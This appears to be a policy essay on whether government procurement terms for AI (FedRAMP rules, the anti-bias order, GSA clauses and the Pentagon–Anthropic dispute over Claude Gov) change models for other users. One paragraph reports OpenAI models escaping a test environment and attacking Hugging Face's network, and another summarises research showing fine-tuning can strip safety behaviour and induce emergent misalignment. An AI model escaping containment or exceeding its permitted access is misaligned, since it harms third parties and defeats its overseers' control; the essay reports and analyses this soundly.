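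FedRAMP tightened some of its rules in 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), vendors in the highest security class must report a serious incident within 15 minutes, whereas the old rule allowed an hour for any incident. Every quarter they must list their incidents, the weaknesses they have accepted and the agencies that use the service. They must also give 30 business days' notice before a change that adds substantial new security risks.

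None of this concerns what a model will or won't answer. When FedRAMP began fast-tracking chatbots in August 2025, it asked for features such as single sign-on, which lets staff log in with their work account, and for a guarantee that the vendor would keep each customer's data separate, but it set no condition about harmful answers (FedRAMP, 2025). In June 2026, Amazon's cloud business reported approval at the FedRAMP High level for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and for several open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's filters (AWS, 2026). The approval evidently does not depend on such filters.

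FedRAMP can therefore spread better security for servers and staff, but not safer model behaviour. Some of the security terms also apply only to government customers. Vendors send the 15-minute incident reports to FedRAMP and the affected agencies, so a bank on the same servers gets no warning from them, though it benefits if the vendor gets better at detecting intruders.

OMB wanted other customers to benefit too. In the memo, Young told FedRAMP not to push vendors into separate federal products, and predicted that vendors would build improved security into their core services, "benefiting all customers". Young also ordered a plan for FedRAMP to encourage agencies to leave government-specific cloud infrastructure. In May 2026, FedRAMP (2026) proposed in a draft rule that agencies should encourage commercial services without creating incentives for government-specific ones. The final rules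 that FedRAMP (2026) issued in June omit that line, though agencies' policies must still follow the memo.

The final rules also bar agencies from asking a certified vendor for more information than FedRAMP requires, unless the head of the agency or a delegate finds a demonstrable need. An agency that wanted to examine a model's safety training as part of its security review would probably have to justify the request.

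### Separate servers and the same models

OpenAI sells government agencies a separate configuration of ChatGPT Enterprise, its product for large companies. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* lists how it differs from the standard product. Agencies' software must send requests to a special government address, web search reads stored copies of pages instead of the live web, and some features are missing. An agency that already has a ChatGPT Enterprise workspace can't convert it and has to move its users to a new one. Agencies still get OpenAI's latest family of models.

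Microsoft and Amazon run separate government clouds, Azure Government and AWS GovCloud. Companies in regulated industries can also use GovCloud (AWS, 2026), so a few private customers choose to share the government's hosting.

Anthropic offers its own Claude for Government application and provides its models through Amazon's and Google's clouds. In answers to customers' questions, it describes AI models as "software components, not cloud services" and leaves compliance to the platform that hosts them. It also makes Claude Gov models for national security agencies, which behave differently from its other models.

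The vendors use the same model names for their government and commercial versions, though their documents do not state outright that the weights are identical. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government* lists Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, among others, under their usual names. When the Pentagon chose Gemini for GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff, Google Cloud (2025) quoted chief executive Sundar Pichai as promising them "the same advanced AI that businesses use every day". The government versions could still have a different system prompt or filter.

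Agencies usually get a model after the public does, and the delay varies widely. OpenAI told Nextgov/FCW that federal customers had GPT-5.6 one day after its public release (*OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, 2026). The same models took two months to reach Azure Government (Microsoft, *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models*, 2026). The public release dates below for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 come from *Azure OpenAI GPT-5.4 Availability* (Tomlinson, 2026), a customer's complaint about how slowly Microsoft was adding new models.

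| Government service | Model | Public release | Available to agencies | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT for FedRAMP | GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | July 10, 2026 | One day |
| Azure's Secret and Top Secret clouds | GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | January 15, 2026 | About a month |
| GenAI.mil | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | April 2026 | Eight weeks |
| Azure Government | GPT-5.6 | July 9, 2026 | September 9, 2026 | Two months |
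| AWS GovCloud | GPT-5.4 | March 5, 2026 | June 3, 2026 | Three months |

Classified government clouds can get a new model before less sensitive ones do. According to Microsoft's *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure for U.S. Government Secret and Top Secret* (2026), GPT-5.2 reached the classified clouds in January. In late April, the newest OpenAI model Microsoft listed for the less sensitive Azure Government was still GPT-5.1. By then OpenAI (2026) was offering agencies GPT-5.5 through its own service.

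Anthropic promises to add new models to Claude for Government "shortly after their commercial release" (*Claude for government*), whereas Amazon has each model authorised separately for GovCloud. FedScoop's *Anthropic adds Fable 5.1 to Claude for Government* (2026) reports that agencies had Fable 5.1 by September 9.

These delays suggest that safety properties mostly pass from the public version of a model to the government's, the reverse of what advocates of procurement hope for. The vendor trains a model for everyone, releases it and then moves it to the government's servers, so agencies get whatever refusals the public version already had. The government occasionally gets access first, as when GovCloud became the first Amazon region to offer GPT-5.4 in Kiro, a coding tool, but that didn't change the model.

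The government can also threaten a vendor's authorisation, which could affect how the whole company works. In July 2026, FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, warned developers about their security after OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He said companies that treated security that way should not be selling software to anyone. OpenAI's models still remained available to agencies. If Waterman had made authorisation depend on safer testing, every OpenAI customer would probably have benefited, because the company would have had little reason to run a second, laxer testing operation.

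Agencies are now valuable enough customers to justify separate hosting. Anthropic's *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (October 2026) announced a 40% discount for federal, state and local governments. About 500 of their organisations use Claude. Anthropic estimates the savings at $1 billion. If that is 40% of the normal price, governments would pay about $1.5 billion. But contracts of that size do not make it cheaper to change the product for everyone.

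### Google's shared cloud

In May 2024 Google obtained FedRAMP High authorisation for more than 100 additional services on its ordinary commercial cloud. Google executive Palmer (2024) explained in *Google Cloud Achieves FedRAMP High Authorization on 100+ Additional Services* that agencies use the same data centres as other customers. Encryption and a set of software controls called Assured Workloads keep the agencies' data separate. Washington Technology's *Google Cloud obtains FedRAMP High certification for more than 100 services* (2024) reported that commercial customers would get the same compliant services as the government. Google Cloud also says any customer of Workspace, its office software, gets that level of security without buying a separate "gov cloud".

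In the cost condition, F here would include extra data centres and the ongoing work of keeping two clouds alike. In FedScoop's *Google earns FedRAMP High authorization for more than 100 additional commercial services*, Palmer notes that agencies on the commercial cloud also get more regions, computing and storage. Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business, says the shared cloud lets Google get new software accredited faster than its competitors, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026). But OpenAI's one-day delay suggests that a separate configuration can also be quick, at least at FedRAMP's lower Moderate level.

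It is harder to tell how much other customers gained because of the government. According to Palmer, Google had already invested in infrastructure that is secure by default. If so, FedRAMP partly certified protections that commercial customers would have had anyway. Google Cloud requires customers who need FedRAMP High compliance to use Assured Workloads and a special support service. A company that buys the ordinary cloud gets the same buildings and basic security but not these additional restrictions.

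Agencies on a shared cloud also get parts of the general product that they did not ask for. In its guidance, Google lists features that agencies can't switch off even though FedRAMP has not authorised them, and advises agencies to train their staff not to use them.

Anthropic provides a smaller example of a government standard reaching private customers. It says that Claude Enterprise, its ordinary product for large organisations, has passed an outside assessment against the federal standard for contractors that handle sensitive unclassified information. A law firm with no government work can buy the same product. If Anthropic tightened its security to pass the assessment, the law firm benefits too, but people on free plans may not.

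### Who can train on a user's conversations

An employee may paste unreleased source code or a client's records into a chatbot, and a model trained on that text could later reveal some of it to a stranger. Large customers therefore insist that vendors not train on their data, and vendors agree. OpenAI does not train on data from its FedRAMP product and applies the same retention policies to it as to ChatGPT Enterprise data. Google Cloud guarantees that it does not train its foundation models on data from Gemini for Government customers. Carahsoft's *TX RAMP Level 2 Certification Claude* describes the same restriction for Claude's business product, as well as separate storage for each organisation.

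This practice began before the government asked for it. In March 2023, OpenAI stopped training by default on data from developers who use its API. FedRAMP made data separation a condition for fast-tracking chatbots more than two years later.

Free users have not received the same default as businesses. OpenAI's policy has been to train on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts, including paid ones, unless the user opts out. Google has warned Gemini app users in its privacy notice that human reviewers read some of their chats, and that it may keep those chats for up to three years even if the user deletes them.

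In 2025 Anthropic widened the gap between its consumer and business terms. Until then it generally had not trained on consumer chats unless users gave feedback or its safety systems flagged a conversation. In August it asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans to let it train on their new and resumed chats and coding sessions, using a pop-up with permission switched on by default. For users who agreed, the retention period rose from 30 days to five years. The change did not apply to business, government, education or API customers. Large customers therefore kept a contractual protection that became weaker for consumers using the same models.

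The cost condition predicts this result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that treating business data separately costs $1 million and that the vendor has 500 million free users. Separate treatment is then cheaper if giving free users the business terms would cost more than a fifth of a cent per user. It could easily cost more than that, because conversations are useful for training and most people never change the default.

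Ordinary ChatGPT users did get an option to refuse in April 2023, less than two months after the change for API customers, when OpenAI let them turn off their chat history and so keep new conversations out of training. Business customers may have helped by showing that OpenAI could run its products without training on every conversation. But pressure from Italy's data protection authority seems a likelier cause. It had blocked ChatGPT at the end of March and demanded that people get more control over their data. As with the Air Force's Windows settings, the option protects only the people who find and use it.

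### Retention, audit logs and health data

Some business customers negotiate "zero data retention", under which the vendor doesn't store their requests and answers after processing them. Anthropic overrode that term for its most capable models in June 2026. IntuitionLabs' *Zero Data Retention for Claude and Anthropic*, a consultancy's analysis, reports that customers must accept 30 days of retention to use Claude Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5. Developers can limit retention to the workspaces where they want these models and keep the old terms elsewhere.

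The most likely reason is that Anthropic wants to be able to investigate misuse of its strongest models. The company was willing to lose some sales to customers who insist on zero retention and therefore can't use those models. Large customers evidently can't always keep an exception when a vendor decides that a rule must apply to every user of a model.

Access to audit logs still depends on the plan, as it did for some of Microsoft's logs before the 2023 breach. Claude Enterprise includes audit logs, and Claude for Government has its own log. The Team plan, for smaller organisations, has no audit logs. It does have single sign-on, which now reaches smaller businesses but would do little for a person with one free account.

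Contractual protections for health data can be narrow. US law requires a hospital or insurer to sign a business associate agreement with any vendor that handles patient records for it. IntuitionLabs reports that Claude Enterprise, the Anthropic API and Claude Cowork, a tool for longer tasks, each have their own eligibility rules, so an agreement for one does not automatically cover the others. A person who types symptoms into a free chatbot has no such agreement, and US health privacy law generally doesn't cover the conversation. The hospital's requirement gives the vendor no reason to extend the same protections to that person.

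### Filters that customers can adjust

A school and a crisis hotline need different answers to questions about self-harm. Cloud platforms can serve both with the same model weights by letting each customer adjust the filters. Microsoft's standard filters on Azure cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default they block content that they rate as medium or high in severity. Customers can make the filters stricter without approval, but Microsoft has required approval to turn them off. If the school makes its filters stricter, the filters for Azure's other customers don't change.

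Government security rules can also remove a filter. Google offers an optional filter called Model Armor, which screens for harmful content, leaks of sensitive data and prompt injection (hidden instructions planted in text that a model reads). FedRAMP has authorised it at the High level, but in September 2026 the Defense Department's information systems agency was still reviewing it for Impact Level 4, one of the military's security levels. Google therefore told military customers at that level, in its guidance, to turn Model Armor off. They kept the refusals that Google had trained into the model, but lost a safeguard that a private company on the same cloud could use.

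### Fine-tuned models

A customer who wants a model to behave differently can also pay to have it fine-tuned. The customer supplies examples, and the vendor uses them to train either a copy of the model or a small set of extra weights that it attaches to the shared ones. Only that customer uses the result, so an insurer can have a model fine-tuned on its claims forms without affecting other users.

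Fine-tuning can also remove safety behaviour that other versions of the model still have. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* that a small amount of harmful training data could undo much of a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests. Ordinary, harmless training data also weakened it, though less. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. Some of the models then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming.

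Vendors have since replaced the models in those experiments, and they can screen customers' training data and test the fine-tuned models. But the findings weaken the case for using post-training to add a required property. A property trained into the shared weights may spread further than a filter, but another customer can more easily remove it by accident by fine-tuning the model. A vendor that runs the fine-tuned model on its own servers can keep the same filter in place.

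Customers who run a model themselves can lose both protections. Google's cloud gives agencies access to more than 200 models, including open-source ones from other developers. Google keeps its servers authorised, but if an agency installs an outside model, the agency, not Google, has to check that the model meets the government's rules.

### Apple's Gemini-based models

Apple has obtained a much larger kind of custom version. In a joint statement in January 2026, Apple and Google confirmed a multi-year agreement to build the next generation of Apple's foundation models on Gemini. The models would run on Apple's devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its system for processing requests without keeping users' data. Bloomberg had reported in November 2025 that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year.

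That is roughly twice Epoch AI's estimate of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. A customer spending that much can pay for changes to the weights as well as the hosting, which few other buyers could do. Apple had a strong reason to do so because it sells its products partly on privacy and would not want to send users' requests through Google's ordinary service.

Apple also differs from a government agency because it passes the model on to the owners of more than two billion devices. If Apple required Google to add a safety property to Apple's version, many of those owners would get it without asking. People who use Gemini directly would get it only if Google also built it into the models the two companies share.

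## Claude Gov and the Pentagon's demand for fewer limits

Large customers sometimes want a model with fewer limits. Anthropic trains Claude Gov, its set of models for US national security agencies, to refuse less than its other models in some situations, and supplies it under looser terms. In early 2026 the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic also give up its last two contractual limits on military use. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded it from military contracts. There is no public sign that the demand changed the Claude models everyone else uses.

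### How Claude Gov differs from the general models

Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, about three months after the Pentagon had started using it. Anthropic says the models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and are better at understanding intelligence documents, interpreting cybersecurity data and working in languages that matter to national security. Only people who work in classified environments can use them. A person familiar with the models said they could run on top secret systems, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*.

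Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. But models can behave differently after the same testing, and the announcement includes no results showing how much less often Claude Gov refuses requests.

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to think and behave, does not settle the matter either. The January 2026 version covers Anthropic's general-access models. Anthropic says some models it trains for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution, and that it will keep working out how to align them with the document's core objectives. Anthropic does not say whether Claude Gov is one of these models.

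Claude Gov differs from other versions of Claude in at least three layers. Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the later dispute in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which describes the differences in two of these layers, the filter and the contract.

| Layer | General commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions | Anthropic also trains the model to refuse less with classified information |
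| Filter | Detects harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene | Records a risk score for each prompt but cannot intervene |
| Contract | The ordinary usage policy | Fewer restrictions, with permission for offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

Anthropic can't see Claude Gov's risk scores or the military's prompts, so it had no technical means of enforcing its usage policy and had to rely on the Pentagon to follow the contract.

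Anthropic has not said at what stage of training Claude Gov splits from the general models. Post-training is the most likely stage, because the cost of a second full training run would have been hard to justify. The Pentagon's July 2025 agreement with Anthropic was worth at most $200 million over two years, less than half of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

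In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On January 9, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

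Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave different reasons for the two bans. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. More reliable models could eventually remove the first objection, but the second would remain until the law changed.

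Amodei told the Pentagon that these proposals came from knowing how the models behave and fail, and were not meant to second-guess how it conducts operations. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another vendor if Anthropic was not the right one.

The Pentagon argued that the law already limits what the military may do, and that a supplier should not add its own limits. Hegseth demanded "full, unrestricted access to Anthropic's models for every LAWFUL purpose". Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Amodei, wrote that Anthropic was seeking an "operational veto". According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the bans.

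Michael also cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on January 3. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would make its software stop working. Before the Pentagon acted against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use of Claude.

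The worry about exceptions is reasonable, since a commander can't wait for a company to respond. But a vendor that refuses to negotiate exceptions would be even less flexible. Lin also found no evidence that Anthropic had asked for any role in operations beyond its usage policy.

On February 24 Hegseth met Amodei and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first treated Claude as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential.

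Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours, according to ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

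Anthropic received the formal notice on March 4. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract, writing "I think we are very close here."

### The two court rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. It filed both cases on March 9. Lin blocked the measures before her on March 26, but on April 8 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. MeriTalk reported that this left Anthropic excluded from Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies.

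The laws define a supply chain risk differently, which explains much of the difference between the final rulings.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a defence procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest description of the threat | To "subvert" a system | To "manipulate" a system |
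| Ruling | August 27: designation set aside | September 25: designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

Lin held that Section 3252 is about covert sabotage, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that it had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all business with Anthropic. Lin's ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another AI vendor.

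In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin's ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential AI vendor keeps control over lawful uses. Thayer is at the America First Policy Institute (AFPI), an advocacy group that sided with the Pentagon.

The D.C. Circuit's majority shared this concern. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. Under that reading, a vendor can pose a supply chain risk without bad intent, because the test is "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as Katsas wrote. Anthropic trains Claude to decline some tasks, and Katsas noted that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped government users from getting what they asked for (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds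 Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

Anthropic replied that it has no "kill switch" and can't reach a model once the military has installed it. The majority answered that the Pentagon would also need later models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Each new version would therefore give Anthropic another chance to decide what Claude will refuse, even if it could never change the versions already installed.

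Lin had described a safeguard against this. Anthropic can't update an installed model the way other companies update software, so it has to supply a new one. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test the new model before anyone uses it in operations. An unwanted refusal would often show up in those tests, and the military could keep the old model while it looked for another supplier.

However, tests can't rule out every hidden behaviour. Government lawyers told Lin that AI models are too large and opaque for the Pentagon to evaluate like hardware. This is a fair point, since customers can use a flawed component for a long time without noticing, as they did with the weak random number generator in RSA's library. But the same problem applies to every developer's frontier models, and the government conceded in Lin's court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

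The government therefore argued that Anthropic was harder to trust than its competitors. Its lawyer warned at the May hearing in Washington of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). The majority accepted that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on regulating AI.

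Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the words next to "manipulate" in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", show that Congress meant deceptive and subversive acts. She thought the law did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to agree to the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that had supported Anthropic in court, made a similar argument. In its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), Burke Kappler wrote that the ruling could turn a protection against foreign espionage into a way of coercing suppliers.

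Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better, because a definition that covers every vendor able to make its product decline a task would cover most software companies. But the majority had a textual reason to read the 2018 law more broadly than the older Section 3252, because Congress wrote "any person" instead of "an adversary". Katsas said the court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition.

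On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing in its petition that the Pentagon had changed its argument during the litigation. The Pentagon first described Anthropic as able to interfere with Claude during operations, then said its "true concern" was changes "before the deployment of each new version", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

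### What other vendors accepted

OpenAI's agreement permits the Pentagon to use its models for all lawful purposes. When it announced the deal, OpenAI said that it, too, opposed mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It planned to protect those limits partly by providing the models only through the cloud, running its own safety filters and having staff with security clearances work with the military.

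In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He runs OpenAI's main rival and wrote the memo on the day his company lost the Pentagon's business, so his judgement deserves somewhat less weight.

Unlike Anthropic's contractual bans, a filter can stop a request. Anthropic could not even have seen a violation. But a filter would struggle to enforce a ban on mass surveillance. A request to match names with phone records looks much the same in a lawful search for one suspect as in a programme that covers millions of people. The difference lies in what the agency does with thousands of answers, and a filter that checks answers one at a time may miss it. OpenAI could also face a dispute if its filter blocked something the contract allows.

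OpenAI's filters don't fit well with the majority's reasoning. Because OpenAI runs them itself, it can in principle block a task during an operation, whereas Anthropic had no access to Claude once the military had installed it. If the Pentagon had worried most about a vendor's ability to block tasks, OpenAI's arrangement should have worried it more. The Pentagon seems to have cared more about whether the vendor claimed a right to forbid lawful uses.

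Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns. His January order covers any contract for AI services, so Google, which supplies Gemini to GenAI.mil, has presumably accepted the clause or will have to. But contractual permission does not remove the refusals Google has trained into Gemini for everyone, so soldiers will still encounter them unless Google trains a separate version for the military.

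### The effect on other Claude users

A demand for fewer limits would endanger the public if the vendor had only one version of its model and loosened it for everyone. The evidence suggests that Anthropic avoided this by making the changes only in Claude Gov. Its commercial models still had a stricter usage policy and filters that could intervene. The two bans in dispute were also contract terms, so Anthropic could have met the Pentagon's demand by deleting them from the Pentagon's contract alone.

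The cost condition predicts the same outcome. Here c includes the damage to Anthropic if some users misuse the looser model, and F was close to zero because Claude Gov already existed. Few ordinary customers would pay extra for permission to run autonomous weapons, so Anthropic had little to gain by offering it.

A smaller case from 2025 supports the same conclusion. A general commercial version of Claude was refusing some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners to let the CDC use the model in a way that suited the agency's "mission and expertise". That wording suggests an exception for one expert customer, though Lin does not explain exactly what Anthropic changed.

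Some of the work on Claude Gov could still reach the public. If Anthropic learned how to make a model refuse less often when given harmless documents marked secret, it might use the same method to reduce needless refusals in its public models. Users would welcome that, so c would be negative. Anthropic has not said whether this has happened.

The Pentagon's reaction affected other users more directly than its original demand did. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic about the risks of being associated with the company. One partner with a multi-million-dollar Anthropic contract switched from Claude to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, so people on that project got a different developer's safety properties because of a dispute about military use. Lin's injunction limited such effects, and in October Anthropic was again announcing discounts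 for civilian agencies.

The ruling in Washington could also affect developers' general terms. A company that hopes to sell to the military may avoid public limits that it would later have to defend or abandon. Employees of major AI companies told Lin that the government's actions could discourage open discussion of catastrophic misuse. No developer is known to have weakened its general model for this reason, but there would be little evidence if a company had decided not to adopt a limit.

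### Why a separate version did not end the conflict

The Pentagon already had its own models, servers and usage policy when the dispute began, and these had settled many earlier disagreements, such as whether Claude could help with offensive cyber operations. A separate version works well when the vendor objects only to giving other users the property that the customer wants. Here, Anthropic objected to what the Pentagon itself might do with Claude, and said that giving up the limits would "erode the very purpose" of the company.

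The vendor's calculation therefore needs another term, d, for what the vendor thinks it would lose by supplying the customer's version on the customer's terms, including harm to its reputation, its staff's morale and its own principles. A separate version then leaves the vendor with V − F − d instead of V − F. If refusing costs nothing, the vendor refuses when d is greater than V − F, which can happen even when the separate version is cheap.

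Refusing had a cost in this case. If the customer can impose a penalty P, the vendor will refuse only when d is greater than V − F + P. Anthropic feared that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Suppose P was $2 billion, F was zero, and, generously, the whole $200 million agreement would have been profit. A vendor that cared only about money would then have accepted any terms that cost it less than $2.2 billion, or 11 times the value of the agreement.

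Anthropic refused anyway. It may have thought the two limits were worth the penalty, or expected the courts to remove much of it, which Lin later did. It may also have thought that giving in would drive away customers and employees who had chosen the company for its stance on safety.

Anthropic's refusal protected the public less than it might seem to, because the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI the same day. A ban on mass surveillance mostly protects people who don't use the model, so it matters little to them which company's model an agency uses. One vendor's refusal would help them only if the other vendors kept an equally effective limit, or if Claude were so much better that the agency could not do the same work without it.

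The government did not entirely stop using Anthropic's models. Lin cites news reports from April 2026, when the Pentagon was defending the designation in court, that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Claude Mythos, Anthropic's model with advanced hacking skills. This weakens the claim that the company was too dangerous to deal with. It also suggests that a vendor with a product the government badly wants can refuse some terms and still make other sales.

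A government could use the same kind of penalty to demand more safety, by threatening to exclude any vendor whose models lacked a required protection. The threat could persuade a vendor to accept terms that would cost it more than the contract brings in. But the threat alone would not make the protection spread to other users, because the vendor could limit it to a separate version for the government.

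## The US government's rule against ideological bias in AI

Since July 2025, a presidential order has required that any large language model (LLM, the kind of model behind chatbots) bought by US agencies be truthful and politically neutral. Because the rule concerns how a model answers, it is a more direct test than a hosting requirement of whether a purchase term can change a model for everyone. So far it seems to have affected what vendors publish more than how their models behave. The government has also softened its contract terms after vendors objected, bringing them closer to what the vendors were already selling.

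### The order and its two principles

President Trump signed the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) on July 23. Agencies may buy only LLMs whose developers followed two "Unbiased AI Principles":

- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
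- **Ideological neutrality.** The model should be nonpartisan and should not manipulate its answers in favour of "ideological dogmas", for which the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the example. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order lets vendors meet part of the second principle, the requirement to be open about ideological judgements, by disclosing the system prompt, the model's specifications or test results. Vendors do not need to build a new model to meet that part.

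The order does not require vendors to sell the same model to other customers, and it states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models in the private marketplace".

### What vendors have to document

The details came in December, in the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), also known as M-26-04. Agencies must ask every LLM vendor for four things:

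- the usage policy;
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as the training process, known risks and test scores;
- guides or tutorials for users;
- a way to report answers that break the principles, for which a general inbox is enough.

Frontier developers already published most of this, so meeting the minimum takes them little extra work. An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, filters, bias tests, training done abroad and training steps that affect accuracy. Under the memo, though, agencies should avoid demanding weights or other sensitive technical data where practicable.

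Documents such as system cards can help other users if the vendor publishes them. The memo doesn't require publication, however, and the public doesn't benefit from a bias test that a vendor gives to one agency in confidence.

The memo exempts national security systems, though it encourages agencies to apply the principles there. It also exempts models that agencies get under a free open-source licence. It will expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it. A vendor would have little reason to redesign its training for a rule that may last only two years.

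### The contract clause from March to October 2026

The General Services Administration (GSA) turned the principles into a standard contract clause. It published a first draft in March 2026 (*Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, GSA, 2026) and asked for comments on a second in June (*General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology*, GSA, 2026). *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes the final text, which took effect on October 19.

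| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duty | "Commercial efforts" to ensure that the model follows the principles | Ensure that the model follows the principles | "Reasonable efforts" to make the model accurate and objective |
| Ban on ideological bias | Yes, with DEI as the example | Yes, without naming DEI | Mostly gone |
| Government tests | At any time, with benchmarks it need not disclose | The same, unless it acts against the vendor over bias | A right to test for bias, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and more |
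| Vendor's share of decommissioning costs | No cap | A cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the order |
| Notice of changes that increase bias or weaken safety | Within seven days | Within seven days | Within seven days |

The June draft was stricter than the March one on neutrality. A contractor could no longer excuse a biased answer by pointing to its supplier's ordinary commercial practices (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). But the draft also added protections for contractors. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) lists written notice and a chance to fix the problem before the government ends a contract, and a promise that contractors need not disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets.

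The final clause requires contractors to use reasonable efforts to "design, train, and configure" the model for accuracy. This includes training, where a change would be most likely to reach every user. But a developer can probably show reasonable efforts by describing what it already does for all its customers. The phrase "unbiased AI principles" remains in one requirement, that contractors provide related documents and testing methods on request.

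Two provisions of the March draft would have made the government's requirements less likely to spread to other users. One barred the model from refusing a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", but specified that this did not require retraining or any change to the weights. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* concludes that the provision was aimed at system prompts, filters and limits on use, which a vendor can change for one customer. The law firm also saw a conflict with the truth-seeking principle, because developers often train or instruct a model to decline questions that it can't answer reliably. GSA dropped the provision in June.

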